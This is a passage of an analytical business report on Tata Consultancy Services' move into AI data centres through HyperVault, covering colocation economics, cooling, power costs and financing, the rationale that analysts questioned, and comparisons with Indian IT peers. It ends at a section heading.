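# Tata Consultancy Services' move into AI data centres: HyperVault and its first customer, OpenAI

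## What TCS sells, and how data centre space is rented

Tata Consultancy Services (TCS) is an Indian company that writes, runs and maintains software for other organisations. In October 2025 it announced that it would build data centres for artificial intelligence in India, with up to 1 gigawatt of capacity, at an expected cost of $6 billion to $7 billion. It set up a subsidiary, HyperVault AI Data Center Limited, to do the work. TPG, an American private equity firm, agreed in November 2025 to fund part of the project, and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, became the first customer in February 2026. A 1-gigawatt campus in Hyderabad, in southern India, was announced in September 2026.

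HyperVault rents out data centre space. It constructs the buildings and supplies power and cooling, and its tenants install and run their own computers there. This was a new business for TCS, with very different capital needs from its existing work.

### TCS before the plan

TCS was founded in 1968 and belongs to the Tata Group, a conglomerate whose holding company, Tata Sons, owned 71.74% of its shares in March 2025, according to TCS's *Integrated Annual Report 2024-25* (2025). Customers pay it to build and modernise software, run their computer systems and take over office work such as claims processing. Most of them are large companies abroad. North America brought in 48.2% of revenue and India only 8.6%. Banks, insurers and other financial firms were the largest industry group, at 37%. In India, TCS's *Business Responsibility & Sustainability Report* (2025) lists central government departments,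 state governments and private companies among its customers. Until 2025, TCS dealt with data centres mainly as a contractor. For example, the annual report describes a contract with Xerox under which TCS will move that company's ageing data centres into Azure, Microsoft's cloud.

Indian companies often state amounts in crore (one crore is ten million). Their financial years run from April to March and are named after the year they end in, so FY25 ended in March 2025. In FY25 TCS had revenue of ₹255,324 crore, or $30.18 billion in its dollar results (TCS, 2025). At that year's average exchange rate of about ₹84.6 to the dollar, ₹1,000 crore was worth about $118 million.

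TCS mostly sells its employees' time. It had 593,314 employees at the end of September 2025, after a round of job cuts, according to its *Earnings Conference Call* (2025). Staff costs made up three quarters of its expenses in FY25. Its property, plant and equipment had a book value of ₹10,978 crore, about 7% of total assets and less than a quarter of customers' unpaid bills. TCS spent ₹2,917 crore (about $345 million) on property and equipment in FY25. It had no debt apart from lease obligations, and its dividends for the year came to ₹45,588 crore, or 94% of profit.

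Investors call a company like this "asset-light", and they judge it partly by its return on equity (ROE), which is yearly profit divided by shareholders' capital. TCS made a profit of ₹48,797 crore in FY25 on average equity of roughly ₹93,500 crore, an ROE of 52.2%. Good margins explain part of that figure. The rest comes from low equity, since a company that needs few buildings and machines can pay its profits to shareholders instead of keeping them in the business. The Week's *TCS Q2 net up 1.4 pc on wider margins* (2025), which describes TCS as India's largest IT services firm, reported a net profit of ₹12,075 crore for the July–September quarter alone.

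### What the landlord provides and what the tenant brings

HyperVault is in the colocation business, which means renting out space with power, cooling and network connections where customers install their own computers. *Retail vs wholesale* (Rogers, 2025), written for the Uptime Institute, an organisation that certifies and surveys data centres, describes two types of colocation. Retail customers rent a rack or part of one on standard terms, while wholesale customers rent at least a closed-off suite and negotiate all the terms. In the largest wholesale deals, the landlord designs and builds a whole building to the tenant's specification and leases it to them, typically for more than ten years. The biggest wholesale tenants are hyperscalers, companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google that run cloud computing at very large scale.

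The landlord first secures land and a connection to the electricity grid. A substation lowers the voltage from the transmission lines. Inside the building, batteries can carry the load briefly while backup generators start. Cooling plant removes the heat, and cables link the site to telecom networks. Much of this equipment is duplicated. In a call with investors about the data centre plan, TCS (2025) described bringing in power from two substations so that a fault at one would not cut power to the site.

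Data centres need so much duplication because tenants expect them to run almost without interruption. Orrick's *Data Centers* (2026), a law firm's guide to leasing, gives the industry norm as 99.999% availability, or about five minutes of downtime a year. Office landlords are usually shielded from liability for the first few days of a power failure, a protection that data centre landlords lack. Torys' *Watt's the difference?* (2026), from another law firm, describes data centre leases with binding limits on outages, temperature and humidity. Landlords who miss these limits commonly owe rent credits, and repeated failures can let the tenant end the lease.

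In a colocation deal, the landlord provides the passive infrastructure (land, building, power and cooling) and the tenant buys the active infrastructure (chips, servers and storage). TCS said in October 2025 that its plan covered only the passive part.

The split matters because the two kinds of equipment age differently. Deepesh Nanda, who spoke as a subject expert on the call with TCS, expected a data centre's passive equipment to run for at least 15 years before a major overhaul, and its power gear for at least 25. Some operators now aim to replace their servers in under four years, according to the *Uptime Institute Global Data Center Survey 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026). A landlord that supplies only the passive equipment therefore avoids both the cost of the chips and the risk that they become obsolete before they have paid for themselves. TCS's finance chief, Samir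 Seksaria, gave much the same reasons for staying out of the active part unless an individual customer's contract justified it. However, a landlord that does so earns only rent, with no share of the computing revenue.

### Megawatts, racks and heat

The industry measures a data centre's capacity in megawatts (MW) of power, or gigawatts (GW) of 1,000 MW each, rather than by floor area. The electricity supply limits how many computers the building can run, and the expensive equipment (transformers, generators, cooling plant) has to grow with the power. Torys notes that landlords often price rent per kilowatt of power committed to the tenant.

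Computers sit in racks, which are cabinets about the size of a wardrobe, and the power that one rack draws is its density. Most racks are still modest. When Donnellan and colleagues surveyed more than 800 owners and operators in the spring of 2026, the commonest answer for a typical rack was 4 to 5 kilowatts (kW). The average had just passed 11 kW, but a handful of very dense sites accounted for much of that; without them it was 7.8 kW. About three quarters of respondents had no rack at all of 30 kW or more. (The survey counts facilities and not megawatts, so a huge AI site weighs no more in it than a small corporate one, and it probably understates how much of the industry's power goes to dense racks.)

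AI hardware needs far more power per rack. Large AI models run on many chips that exchange data constantly, so manufacturers pack the chips close together to work as one machine. One GB200 NVL72 rack from the chip designer NVIDIA holds 72 of them. NVIDIA contrasts the 20 kW racks of older data centres with more than 135 kW per rack in today's largest facilities, and DatacenterDynamics, a trade publication, reported that the company was planning for 600 kW per rack.

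It takes 20,000 racks drawing 5 kW each to use 100 MW, but only about 740 drawing 135 kW each.

Almost all the electricity that enters a rack leaves it as heat. A 135 kW rack gives off as much heat as 90 room heaters of 1.5 kW, from a space the size of a wardrobe, and fans cannot move enough air through it to keep the chips within their limits. Water carries more than 3,000 times as much heat as the same volume of air. Liquid cooling pipes fluid to metal plates that sit against the chips, then out to equipment that releases the heat outdoors. NVIDIA designed its Vera Rubin racks for liquid at 45°C, which is warm enough to shed heat into outside air for most of the year, even in a hot country. This reduces the need for chillers, which use a lot of energy.

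A landlord building a data centre must decide early which kind of tenant it is for, because pipes, pumps and heavy power feeds belong in the original design. Big changes to a working data centre are expensive and may interrupt the tenants. A building designed for 135 kW racks suits AI companies and hyperscalers very well, but an ordinary corporate tenant with 8 kW racks would have little reason to pay for its costly features.

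### Power usage effectiveness

Cooling and electrical losses use power too. The usual measure of this overhead is power usage effectiveness (PUE), the total power a data centre draws divided by the power its computers use. A PUE of 1.0 would mean no overhead.

A site whose computers use 100 MW draws 130 MW in total at a PUE of 1.3 and 150 MW at a PUE of 1.5. The extra 20 MW does no computing, and over a year at full load it comes to about 175 million kilowatt-hours. If the grid connection is fixed at 150 MW, a landlord can let 100 MW to tenants at a PUE of 1.5 and about 115 MW at 1.3. A site's stated capacity can mean either the computers' power or the total draw, and the two may differ by a third or more.

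Donnellan and colleagues put the industry's average ratio at 1.52 in 2026. It has barely moved in seven years because old sites stay in use. New buildings routinely reach 1.3 or lower where the design and climate allow. TCS's existing data centres averaged 1.59 in FY25. Comparisons between individual sites need some care because climate and the amount of backup equipment affect the ratio, and it leaves out water use and the efficiency of the computers themselves.

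PUE also affects what the tenant pays. Under one common wholesale arrangement that Rogers describes, the tenant pays a fixed fee for the capacity it has reserved, plus the metered cost of its electricity at the supplier's price, so it bears any change in that price. To cover cooling, the landlord multiplies the metered figure by a PUE that both sides agreed at the design stage. If that PUE is 1.3 and the computers use 100 MW, the tenant pays for 130 MW. If the site actually draws 135 MW, the landlord pays for the other 5 MW, and if it draws 125 MW, the landlord keeps the difference.

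### Why the contract comes before the loan

Data centre builders usually borrow a large part of the cost, because borrowing raises the return on their own money. In an invented example, a building costs ₹100 crore and earns ₹15 crore a year after running costs. An owner who pays for all of it makes 15%. An owner who borrows ₹70 crore at 9% pays ₹6.3 crore in interest and keeps ₹8.7 crore on the ₹30 crore invested, a 29% return before repaying any of the loan. But if income halves, the second owner keeps only ₹1.2 crore, or 4%. If the building is empty, that owner still owes all the interest.

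This is why the anchor customer is important. It is the tenant that takes most of a building or phase, and its contract justifies the construction. If the anchor has signed a lease of ten years or more, a lender can count on a known rent from a known company, and will lend more and charge less. Without that lease, the lender is betting that the developer will find a tenant for a specialised building that only a few companies in the world could fill. TCS told investors that it would not build capacity speculatively, and that an anchor would take most or all of each phase.

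Rogers finds that hyperscalers, being few and very large, can push landlords to accept lower margins, and that landlords generally do so for the volume. A landlord with an anchor tenant also depends on that one tenant's ability and willingness to pay for a decade, so a lender has to examine the tenant's finances as closely as the building.

Kawaljeet Saluja, an analyst at Kotak Institutional Equities who moderated the call with TCS, said that hyperscalers in developed markets sign contracts before construction starts, but in India they choose a location and don't sign a firm contract until every approval is in place. If that is right, an Indian builder has to spend its own money on land and permits before it has a contract to show a bank.

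Builders and their backers judge a project by its internal rate of return (IRR), the yearly return at which its future cash flows just repay the money put in. A building that costs ₹100 crore, brings in ₹20 crore a year for ten years and is then worthless has an IRR of about 15%. A year's delay before the first rent lowers the IRR, even if the rent stays the same. ROE covers a whole company for a single year. A data centre with an IRR of 15% can therefore be a good investment, comfortably above the cost of the money, and still lower the ROE of a company whose ROE is above 50%.

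## October 2025: the 1-gigawatt plan and why TCS made it

On 9 October 2025 TCS's board approved a new, wholly owned subsidiary to establish "multiple AI and Sovereign Data Centers" in India. TCS's notice to the stock exchanges, *Disclosure under Regulation 30 of SEBI* (2025), did not include a size, cost or timetable. The chief executive, K. Krithivasan, gave these that evening on the quarterly results call: up to 1 GW, built in phases over five to seven years, at about $1 billion for every 150 MW. TCS incorporated HyperVault on 29 October, according to a second *Disclosure under Regulation 30 of SEBI* (2025), with initial capital of ₹7.5 crore, which is less than $1 million and a tiny fraction of the planned cost.

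The idea seems to have come from the top of the Tata Group. *Why TCS is pouring billions into data centres* (Surendar, Bardia and Sood, 2025) reports that N. Chandrasekaran, chairman of Tata Sons, asked senior TCS executives in April to explore data centres. The group had already left the business once. In 2016 a sister company, Tata Communications, decided its data centres were "non-core" and sold 74% of them to a unit of Singaporean investor Temasek for $634 million. By 2024 it had sold the rest.

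Krithivasan presented the data centres as part of a five-part plan to make TCS the "world's largest AI-led technology services company". TCS would bring AI into its own operations, redesign its services around people working with AI, retrain and recruit staff, build AI products for clients, and take a bigger place among the companies that supply AI. The fifth part included the data centres, a cloud service for Indian customers called SovereignSecure, a quantum computer that TCS is installing with IBM and the state of Andhra Pradesh, and acquisitions. TCS had just bought ListEngage, an American marketing-software consultancy, for $72.8 million, according to Upstox's *TCS Q2 Review* (2025). The data centres would cost $6.5 billion, about 90 times as much.

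### The demand forecast

Krithivasan called unmet demand the most important reason. TCS calculated that India had only 1.2 GW of data centre capacity, that demand could grow almost tenfold in five to six years, and that companies had committed to build only 5 to 6 GW. A tenfold rise would take demand to about 12 GW, leaving a gap of 6 to 7 GW if the committed figure includes existing capacity, or about 5 to 6 GW if it does not. Krithivasan did not say which he meant. TCS's 1 GW would fill between a seventh and a fifth of the gap.

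Three weeks later TCS held a separate investor call about the data centres, where its chief strategy officer, Mangesh Sathe, gave somewhat different figures. The last two rows below are calculated from the others.

| | 9 October call | 31 October call |
|---|---|---|
| Installed capacity in India | 1.2 GW | 1.5 GW |
| Forecast | about 12 GW | 10 to 12 GW |
| Period | 5 to 6 years | 5 to 7 years |
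| Implied multiple | about 10 | 6.7 to 8 |
| Implied growth per year | 47% to 58% | 31% to 52% |

The end figure hardly changed, and the two starting figures may count different things. But the shortage looks less certain under the second set of figures. If demand reached only 10 GW, and builders added 6 GW to the existing 1.5 GW, India would be short by 2.5 GW. Sathe said there was still "significant headroom" after adding up every announced plan, though he gave no total for those plans. TCS did not explain on either call how it had made its forecast.

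Most of the forecast capacity is also not for AI. Deepesh Nanda, the subject expert on the second call, said that AI made up 2% to 4% of the load in Indian data centres, against 10% to 15% worldwide. Sathe expected India to reach a similar share, which would mean 1 to 1.8 GW of AI load in a national total of 10 to 12 GW. TCS wanted to build up to 1 GW designed mainly for AI, and filling all of it would take more than half of that market. Sathe expected the share to keep rising as AI chips replace ordinary processors and governments seek AI capacity of their own. A building for dense racks can also serve a hyperscaler's other work. Still, the plan depended on AI growing much faster in India than data centres in general, and the tenfold figure is little evidence that it would.

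TCS planned to build in phases of 100 to 200 MW and not to build any of them speculatively. If demand fell short of its forecast, it would mostly be left with a smaller business rather than empty data halls.

### Steady income, and who would provide it

The second reason was what management called annuity revenue, meaning rent paid every year under a long contract. TCS's clients were tightly controlling optional spending in 2025, and some had deferred or paused projects they had already agreed to. A tenant that has signed for ten years and filled a building with its own computers can't easily do that.

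In October 2025 no tenant had signed. On the first call, Krithivasan was inconsistent about customer commitments. Asked what other businesses TCS had considered, he said that data centres looked the most attractive, and listed "the demand commitment we could get" among the reasons. When Vibhor Singhal, an analyst at Nuvama Equities, asked about those commitments, he replied: "I did not say demand commitment." He said there was a lot of unmet demand and TCS was having "quite a few conversations" with customers. On 31 October Samir Seksaria, the finance chief, said negotiations were at an early stage, and Nanda spoke of "active interest" and inbound inquiries. The first revenue would in any case come 18 to 24 months later. The steady income was therefore a reasonable expectation, given how colocation works, but TCS had not yet secured it.

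Management expected the tenants to be companies it already knew. Hyperscalers buy services from TCS and sell jointly with it to other companies. TCS also had relationships with the newer AI companies. Krithivasan said that renting space to these companies would strengthen the relationships, which would in turn help TCS fill the space.

Kawaljeet Saluja of Kotak, who moderated the second call, doubted that the connection was so direct. He pointed out that the people at a hyperscaler who choose data centre space are not the people who manage its partnerships with IT services firms, calling these "two different worlds". Sathe answered that the leaders of TCS and of the other companies were making the introductions themselves, and that the other side had been "very forthcoming". That reasonably explains how TCS gets a meeting, but it doesn't show that a good record in software maintenance counts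 for much once the buyer compares rents, power supply and delivery dates. TCS had no signed lease to offer as evidence.

### A place in every layer

Aarthi Subramanian, the chief operating officer, gave a broader reason. She described AI as a stack of layers, with infrastructure at the bottom and applications at the top, and said data centres would let TCS cover all of them. Sathe went further and said TCS could not meet its aspirations without this investment. That claim is hard to test. When an analyst from BNP Paribas asked how TCS would measure whether it was the largest AI-led services company, Krithivasan said he did not have a single metric.

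The commercial argument is that TCS can sell services to the tenants of its data centres. Sathe thought that hyperscalers and AI companies might not have enough staff in India to install the chips and make them work together once a building is ready, so TCS could do it for them. TCS could also help them find Indian customers by working out what applications a company or a ministry would need, and it could run its own SovereignSecure cloud in the buildings. It could then use what it learned to sell services to data centre owners in the United States and Europe, without building anything there itself. Sathe also argued that customers would rather buy all this from one supplier than deal with a landlord and several contractors.

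Analysts pressed on this point more than on any other. Rishi Jhunjhunwala of IIFL asked whether TCS's global revenue would suffer if it did not build data centres, and suggested that investing in software would have suited its business better. Krithivasan agreed that there were many places to invest, but again cited the relationships with hyperscalers and AI companies. After the call, the investment bank Jefferies wrote that the move "has limited synergies", Upstox reported.

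Statements by TCS's own executives give the Jefferies view decent support. Seksaria told analysts the business would have separate management and an entirely separate team from outside TCS. Krithivasan did not expect overseas customers, who bring in more than 90% of revenue, to use the data centres. He also cited sister companies in power, real estate, project management and telecoms as a source of synergy, which Subramanian called "a very unique Tata advantage". But Nanda later said those companies would have to bid against outsiders for the work. Competitive bidding protects TCS's other shareholders from overpaying a Tata company, but it also means the group connection does not guarantee savings.

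The best evidence against the argument came from HCLTech, a large Indian competitor in IT services, which held its results call four days after TCS. Its chief executive, C. Vijayakumar, said that HCLTech was already managing AI data centres for one of the world's large technology companies, and that at least 20 more companies and governments were building such sites (HCLTech, 2025). He saw this as a big opportunity that required no investment in "big assets and data centers and real estate". If that is right, TCS could have sold many of the same services without owning a building. Ownership might give it a better chance of winning the work in its own data centres.

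### What "sovereign" meant

TCS called the planned sites "sovereign" data centres. The Week's *TCS announces 1-GW data centre plan with USD 6.5 bln investment* (2025) placed the announcement in the context of growing calls for data localisation, the policy of keeping a country's data within its borders. "Sovereign" suggests a facility for the state, or at least one under national control. An HSBC analyst asked what the term meant for the choice of customers.

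Krithivasan's answer defined sovereignty by location alone. All the centres would be in India, and TCS expected all the data and computing in them to stay there. The tenants could be anyone who wanted capacity in the country, including AI companies, hyperscalers, Indian businesses and, "to a great extent", the government. Under this definition, a building would be sovereign even if an American company filled it with its own servers.

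A stricter definition would depend on who controls the computers and which country's courts can give orders to their owner. In colocation the tenant controls the computers, and an American tenant in Hyderabad remains subject to American law. Such a site would therefore satisfy an Indian ministry worried only about its data leaving the country, but one worried about dependence on foreign companies would need to check who the tenant was.

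On 31 October, Seksaria used "sovereign" in another sense. He said that any capacity left over by a phase's anchor customer would be available for "enterprise or sovereign" use, where sovereign means a type of customer, roughly the public sector. The SovereignSecure cloud is closer to what most people would understand by the term, because TCS itself runs the service for Indian clients. Sathe said the cloud would use the new buildings as it grew.

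### Surplus cash and the asset-light model

A Macquarie analyst asked why TCS was departing from its asset-light approach. Krithivasan replied that TCS had run private clouds to a limited extent before, had recently launched its sovereign cloud and joined the quantum project, and saw data centres as an important neighbouring business. These earlier ventures were small, though, and Surendar and colleagues note that the planned spending exceeds the total value of TCS's acquisitions in 20 years. Seksaria accepted that the new business would earn a low return on equity but did not expect a significant effect on TCS as a whole.

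He was more direct about the money on the second call. TCS had held surplus funds for a long time, he said, and "we get beaten on both sides", for spending them and for not spending them. When someone asked whether the board had resisted, Seksaria said it had been receptive, given the surplus and TCS's reputation for being conservative, and he called the plan "a bet which we are taking". Executives don't usually volunteer such reasons, so it is more believable that idle cash, and criticism of it, played some part in the decision.

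TCS held $6.3 billion of invested funds at the end of September 2025, close to the estimated cost of the full 1 GW. It never meant to pay for all of that itself, since lenders and partners would contribute, and it kept its policy of returning 80% to 100% of free cash flow to shareholders. (Seksaria defined free cash flow as what is left after investments, so heavy building could still reduce the payout.)

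Surplus cash explains how TCS could afford to bet on AI data centres, but not why it chose to. Infosys, India's other best-known IT services company, used its surplus more simply, to buy back shares. By the end of December 2025 it had completed the largest buyback in its history, worth ₹18,000 crore (about $2 billion), according to Infosys' *Strong Q3 Performance*.

### Slow growth, job cuts and cheaper outsourcing

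Outsiders offered a less flattering explanation, that TCS needed a new business because its old one was weakening. Business Today's *How India's IT giants are reinventing themselves for the AI era* (2026) links the move into data centres to pressure from AI, which is changing outsourcing, and from multinational companies, which are shifting work to offices they run themselves, known as global capability centres. By this account, TCS wants a share of the money its clients now spend on AI.

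Growth was weak. TCS reported revenue of ₹65,799 crore for July to September 2025, 2.4% more than a year earlier, but a falling rupee inflated that figure. At constant exchange rates, revenue fell 3.3%, according to Outlook Business' *TCS Q2 Remains Flat*, and in dollars it had stayed between $7.4 billion and $7.7 billion a quarter for more than a year.

However, a single customer accounts for most of the 3.3% fall. Upstox reported that revenue from India dropped by a third, largely because TCS no longer had income from a big contract with BSNL, the state-owned telecom operator. India had provided 8.9% of revenue a year earlier, so the drop took about 3 percentage points off the total. The rest of the business was flat. International revenue had grown by about 0.7% in FY25, and Krithivasan said only that FY26 would be better. Motilal Oswal, a brokerage, called this guidance "somewhat fuzzy"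 and calculated that growth for the year would probably be between 0.5% and 0.8%.

The job figures attracted more attention. TCS's workforce fell by 19,755 in the quarter, from 613,069 to 593,314. *India's TCS beats quarterly revenue estimates, sees better growth in H2* describes this as the steepest quarterly decline in the company's history. In July TCS had announced plans to cut 2% of its staff during the year, about 12,200 people, mostly in middle and senior management. By October it had dismissed about 1%, or some 6,000 people, and had set aside ₹1,135 crore for severance. NITES, an IT workers' union, accused TCS of hiding the true scale of the cuts, because nearly 8,000 more employees had gone than the company had admitted to. Sudeep Kunnumal, TCS's head of human resources, said the total also included people who resigned and people who left under the company's ordinary performance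 rules.

The rate of voluntary departures gives his explanation some support. TCS put it at 13.3% over the previous 12 months. On a workforce of 613,000, that is about 20,000 people a quarter, as many as the whole net decline. So the record fall came at least as much from TCS replacing few of the people who left as from dismissals. Replacing so few people is still consistent with weak demand for its work.

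The dismissals at TCS are weaker evidence that AI was taking the jobs. TCS attributed them to a skills mismatch, and its competitors faced the same technology but were hiring. Infosys added 8,000 employees in the same quarter, its chief executive said on Infosys' *Q2 FY26 Financial Results Press Conference Call* (2025). At constant exchange rates, revenue also rose 2.9% from a year earlier at Infosys and 4.6% at HCLTech.

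There is better evidence on prices, mostly from HCLTech. Of its ten largest contract renewals that quarter, five grew in yearly value. In the other five, some of the work became cheaper because AI had made it more productive. A quarter earlier, eight of nine large renewals had brought additional business, although samples this small can vary a lot. Vijayakumar estimated that AI could eventually affect 40% to 50% of business process outsourcing, the office work that clients hand over. He estimated productivity gains of 25% to 30% for software development and 10% to 15% for running existing systems, and expected the changes to take years in large teams. Subramanian gave similar figures for software engineering at TCS, with gains of 10% to 15% at first and 20% to 25% later. The chief executive of Wipro, another competitor, said that clients in every industry were looking for lower costs, partly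 through AI (Wipro 2025).

A company that sells its employees' time loses revenue when work takes fewer hours, unless clients spend the savings on something else. Krithivasan told a JPMorgan analyst that clients would save on individual projects but that TCS's engagements would grow overall, because AI made new kinds of project possible. HCLTech and Infosys both gave the example of replacing very old software, which AI has made quicker and cheaper.

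No TCS executive linked the data centres to falling prices or slow growth on either call, so the outsiders' account of the motive is an inference. The slow growth is well documented, and it would make any company more interested in ten years of rent. AI's effect on prices is a plausible but less certain motive, because it was only beginning to show in contracts in October 2025. Data centres could not have quickly fixed either problem, because the first rent was at least 18 months away.

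### How investors reacted

TCS shares fell slightly on 10 October. Upstox reported them down 0.34% in early trading, and Outlook Business reported them down 0.93% in the early afternoon. TCS had published its quarterly results on the same evening as the plan, so it is unclear how much of the fall was due to the data centres. Kotak Neo's *TCS Exploring Partnerships With Global Tech Firms For AI Data Centres* later reported that the shares had lost about 20% in 2026, and attributed investors' mood to competition, stricter visa rules and fear of AI.

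Most brokerages left the new business out of their forecasts. Jefferies thought 1 GW would make TCS one of India's five largest data centre operators but saw limited upside for the company. It cut its earnings estimates by up to 1%, citing weak growth in the main markets. JM Financial welcomed TCS's willingness to use its balance sheet after years of caution. Motilal Oswal described the plan as a low-technology business and mainly a way to invest cash, though one that would bring steady income. Citi and Avendus based their views of TCS mostly on its services business. Citi was cautious because of falling headcount and the risk from AI, while Avendus was positive because of new contracts.

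### What the other IT services companies did

Two weeks after the announcement, Bardia (2025) pointed out in *TCS alone among peers to chart data centre AI path* that TCS was the only one of India's five largest IT services companies moving into AI data centres. The other four were adding AI to the services they already sold. Tech Mahindra, the smallest of the five, was also developing AI models for governments.

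On 16 October, a journalist asked Infosys' chief executive, Salil Parekh, whether he would stay with the asset-light model or spend heavily on AI infrastructure. Parekh said he was "comfortable with the strategy that we have today". On a call with analysts, Infosys (2025) described partnerships with the companies building AI capacity, at every level from chips to deployment. It therefore wanted to work in the same layers as TCS, but as a supplier of services, not an owner.

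Wipro focused on two software platforms, one for developing software and one for running clients' systems. It has also launched a data centre product based on NVIDIA's technology, which DataCenterNews Asia Pacific describes as part of a broader services model.

HCLTech took the clearest position against TCS's approach in October 2025, when Vijayakumar said the company "strongly" believed in an asset-light model. Brokers liked the strategy. According to Moneycontrol, Nomura called it "a step in the right direction", and Jefferies raised its target price for HCLTech's shares from ₹1,304 to ₹1,730. But on 13 July 2026, HCLTech (2026) changed course and announced that it would invest up to ₹3,500 crore in its own AI data centres, which could grow to 50 MW.

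Vijayakumar's reasons were similar to TCS's. He cited demand from AI, a shortage of supply, and the push for digital sovereignty. He added that HCLTech's services for clients around the world would "benefit significantly", a synergy that analysts had doubted in TCS's case. HCLTech had also started to shrink, with its headcount falling by 3,292 in the latest quarter, Outlook Business reported.

HCLTech, a well-informed sceptic, came to find the case for data centres persuasive, although neither it nor TCS had yet earned enough from them to prove it. HCLTech's planned capacity is a twentieth of TCS's. Hsiao (2026) reports in *India's HCLTech plans US$4.4B AI data center* that the first site will be in the eastern state of Odisha, in partnership with the state government and the Indian AI start-up Sarvam. The US$4.4 billion in the headline is more than ten times what HCLTech has said it will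 invest.

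## What TCS planned to build, and what a megawatt should cost and earn

TCS gave its fullest early account of the plan on an investor call on 31 October 2025, when HyperVault was two days old and had no site or customer. Samir Seksaria, the finance chief, and Mangesh Sathe, the strategy chief, spoke about money and markets. Deepesh Nanda, who now runs HyperVault and had held senior roles at Tata Power and GE, answered most of the technical questions.

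The figures they gave were targets, and some were loose, but they are specific enough for a rough estimate of what HyperVault would have to charge its tenants.

### Phases, racks and cooling

TCS would need five to ten phases of 100 to 200 MW each to reach the full gigawatt. K. Krithivasan, the chief executive, had said on TCS's earlier call that he expected an even pace over about six years, or faster if demand allowed. That works out at about 170 MW and $1.1 billion a year.

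Nanda expected each phase to take 18 months from the day the land was available. In October 2025 TCS was still looking at plots in Navi Mumbai, Hyderabad, Bengaluru, New Delhi and Pune. Seksaria nonetheless expected the first revenue around FY27-28, which left little time to find a site. A grid connection can take longer than constructing the building. Anarock's *The blueprint of the digital fortress in India* (2026), a property consultancy's guide to the market, tells developers to allow 12 to 24 months for a high-voltage supply and to apply on the first day of the project. In its model, an imaginary 30 MW site in Navi Mumbai takes 30 months to build. Eighteen months therefore seems achievable mainly on land that already has power nearby.

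The planned racks would draw far more power than those in most data centres. Nanda spoke of 50 to 180 kW per rack, an upper band of around 370 kW, and an average of 240 kW. To reach that average, at least roughly a third of the racks would have to draw close to the maximum. At 240 kW each, 100 MW of computers would fill only about 417 racks.

Kawaljeet Saluja, the moderator, asked whether India needed anything like this. He thought that only training large language models required such racks, and that racks of 10 to 12 kW would be enough for other work. Nanda replied that international AI companies were already asking for capacity in multiples of 100 MW. Sathe would not predict the split between training and inference (running a finished model for its users), but he argued that AI chips need much the same power and cooling for both.

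Sathe is right about the equipment. Whether enough AI companies wanted to put it in India was a separate question, and there the market moved in TCS's favour. Knight Frank's *India Data Centre Market Update 2025* counted 447 MW of colocation agreements signed in India during the year. AI accounted for 78% of that capacity, up from 23% in 2024.

Liquid cooling would handle at least 70% of the heat, and air cooling the rest. Nanda expected this to lower power usage effectiveness (PUE) to between 1.25 and 1.3, against 1.45 to 1.6 for the air-cooled sites then common in India. For every 100 MW of computers, a HyperVault site would draw 15 to 35 MW less than an air-cooled one. The target is not especially ambitious, since Anarock gives 1.1 to 1.2 as achievable for AI sites with liquid cooling, and the research group Epoch AI assumes 1.14 in its model of an American AI site. India's hot climate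 and the remaining air cooling probably explain some of the difference.

Nanda described the design as "Tier 3 plus" on the industry's reliability scale for data centres, and said this was what customers were asking for. In a Tier 3 building, staff can take any piece of power or cooling equipment out of service without shutting down the computers. A Tier 4 building can also keep them running through an unexpected fault, but it usually needs a complete second set of equipment, while Tier 3 needs one spare unit of each kind. Building below Tier 4 therefore saves a good deal of money.

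### Rent, power and networking

Nanda said HyperVault's income would come mainly from rent. It would also earn a margin on the electricity it supplied and charge for network connections at cost. He expected a "relatively high" EBITDA margin (profit before interest, tax and depreciation as a share of revenue), but thought it too early to give revenue or profit per MW. Asked how long the contracts would run and whether the rent would rise over time, Seksaria said only that the contracts would be long-term.

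The margin on power drew the most doubt. Saluja said most Indian contracts with hyperscalers pass the cost of electricity through to the tenant, and asked where a profit would come from. Nanda answered that HyperVault would buy a large share of renewable power, which was cheaper than grid power even when supplied round the clock. HyperVault could then add a margin and still offer tenants a competitive price.

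Saluja then asked whether a hyperscaler would write the power mix into its contract and keep the saving. Nanda called his answer "directional" and said that being competitive on electricity gave HyperVault "a right to earn a higher margin". When Saluja also raised wheeling charges, the fees for carrying power over someone else's lines, Nanda said he had compared the full cost of power delivered to the site.

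He made a reasonable case that HyperVault could buy cheap power, but he did not explain why a large tenant would let its landlord keep the saving. In the market Anarock describes, wholesale leases pass all power costs to the tenant, which supports Saluja. The saving may also shrink. JLL's *APPD Market Report Article* (2025), a property firm's note on Mumbai, reports that state utilities had begun to lower their tariffs, which would narrow the price gap between grid and renewable power.

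Anarock estimates that a data centre's electricity costs ₹8 crore to ₹12 crore per MW a year, about as much as the rent HyperVault would need. A 5% margin on a ₹10 crore bill would bring in ₹0.5 crore per MW a year.

### Two prices for a megawatt

Krithivasan said on 9 October that every 150 MW would cost about $1 billion, or $6.7 million per MW. Three weeks later Nanda estimated about ₹45 crore per MW, or roughly $5.1 million at the exchange rate then (about ₹88 to the dollar). The two estimates differ by about $1.5 billion per gigawatt.

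Krithivasan's figure is nearly ₹14 crore per MW higher than Nanda's, and TCS did not reconcile the two. Nanda said that his figure left out interest during construction, but interest explains only a small part of the gap. If HyperVault borrowed 70% of the cost at 10% and drew the loan evenly over 18 months, interest would add about ₹2.4 crore per MW.

Land may account for some of the rest, because Nanda did not say whether he included it. Anarock's ranges for big sites imply that land costs ₹1 crore to ₹5 crore per MW, and much more near Mumbai.

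Or the two men may have been counting different megawatts. If Nanda meant ₹45 crore per MW of total supply, the cost per MW of computers at a PUE of 1.3 would be ₹58.5 crore, almost exactly Krithivasan's figure of ₹58.7 crore, though the match could be a coincidence.

The figures given on the two calls may also be imprecise. Seksaria agreed when Saluja suggested $600 million to $1 billion for a phase of 100 to 200 MW, which is $5 million to $6 million per MW. Nanda, answering a question about air and liquid cooling, gave a range of ₹35 crore to ₹45 crore per MW and placed TCS near the top. If the two ends of that range represent air-cooled and liquid-cooled buildings, liquid cooling adds almost 30% to the cost. Epoch AI, using an index from the construction consultancy Turner & Townsend, puts the increase at only 7% to 10%. Heavier power equipment for the denser racks may explain the difference.

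Both figures are within the Indian range. Anarock gives ₹40 crore to ₹45 crore per MW for a cheap new site and ₹65 crore to ₹70 crore for an expensive one. Power equipment is the largest item, at ₹14 crore to ₹22 crore, followed by the building and then cooling. Liquid-cooled AI sites are towards the upper end of the range for cooling. A dense, liquid-cooled building is unlikely to be among the cheapest, so Krithivasan's higher figure looks safer for planning. HyperVault's later budget for Hyderabad, which TCS (2026) puts at up to ₹70,000 crore for up to 1 GW, comes to ₹70 crore per MW.

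### Why other estimates for a gigawatt are so much larger

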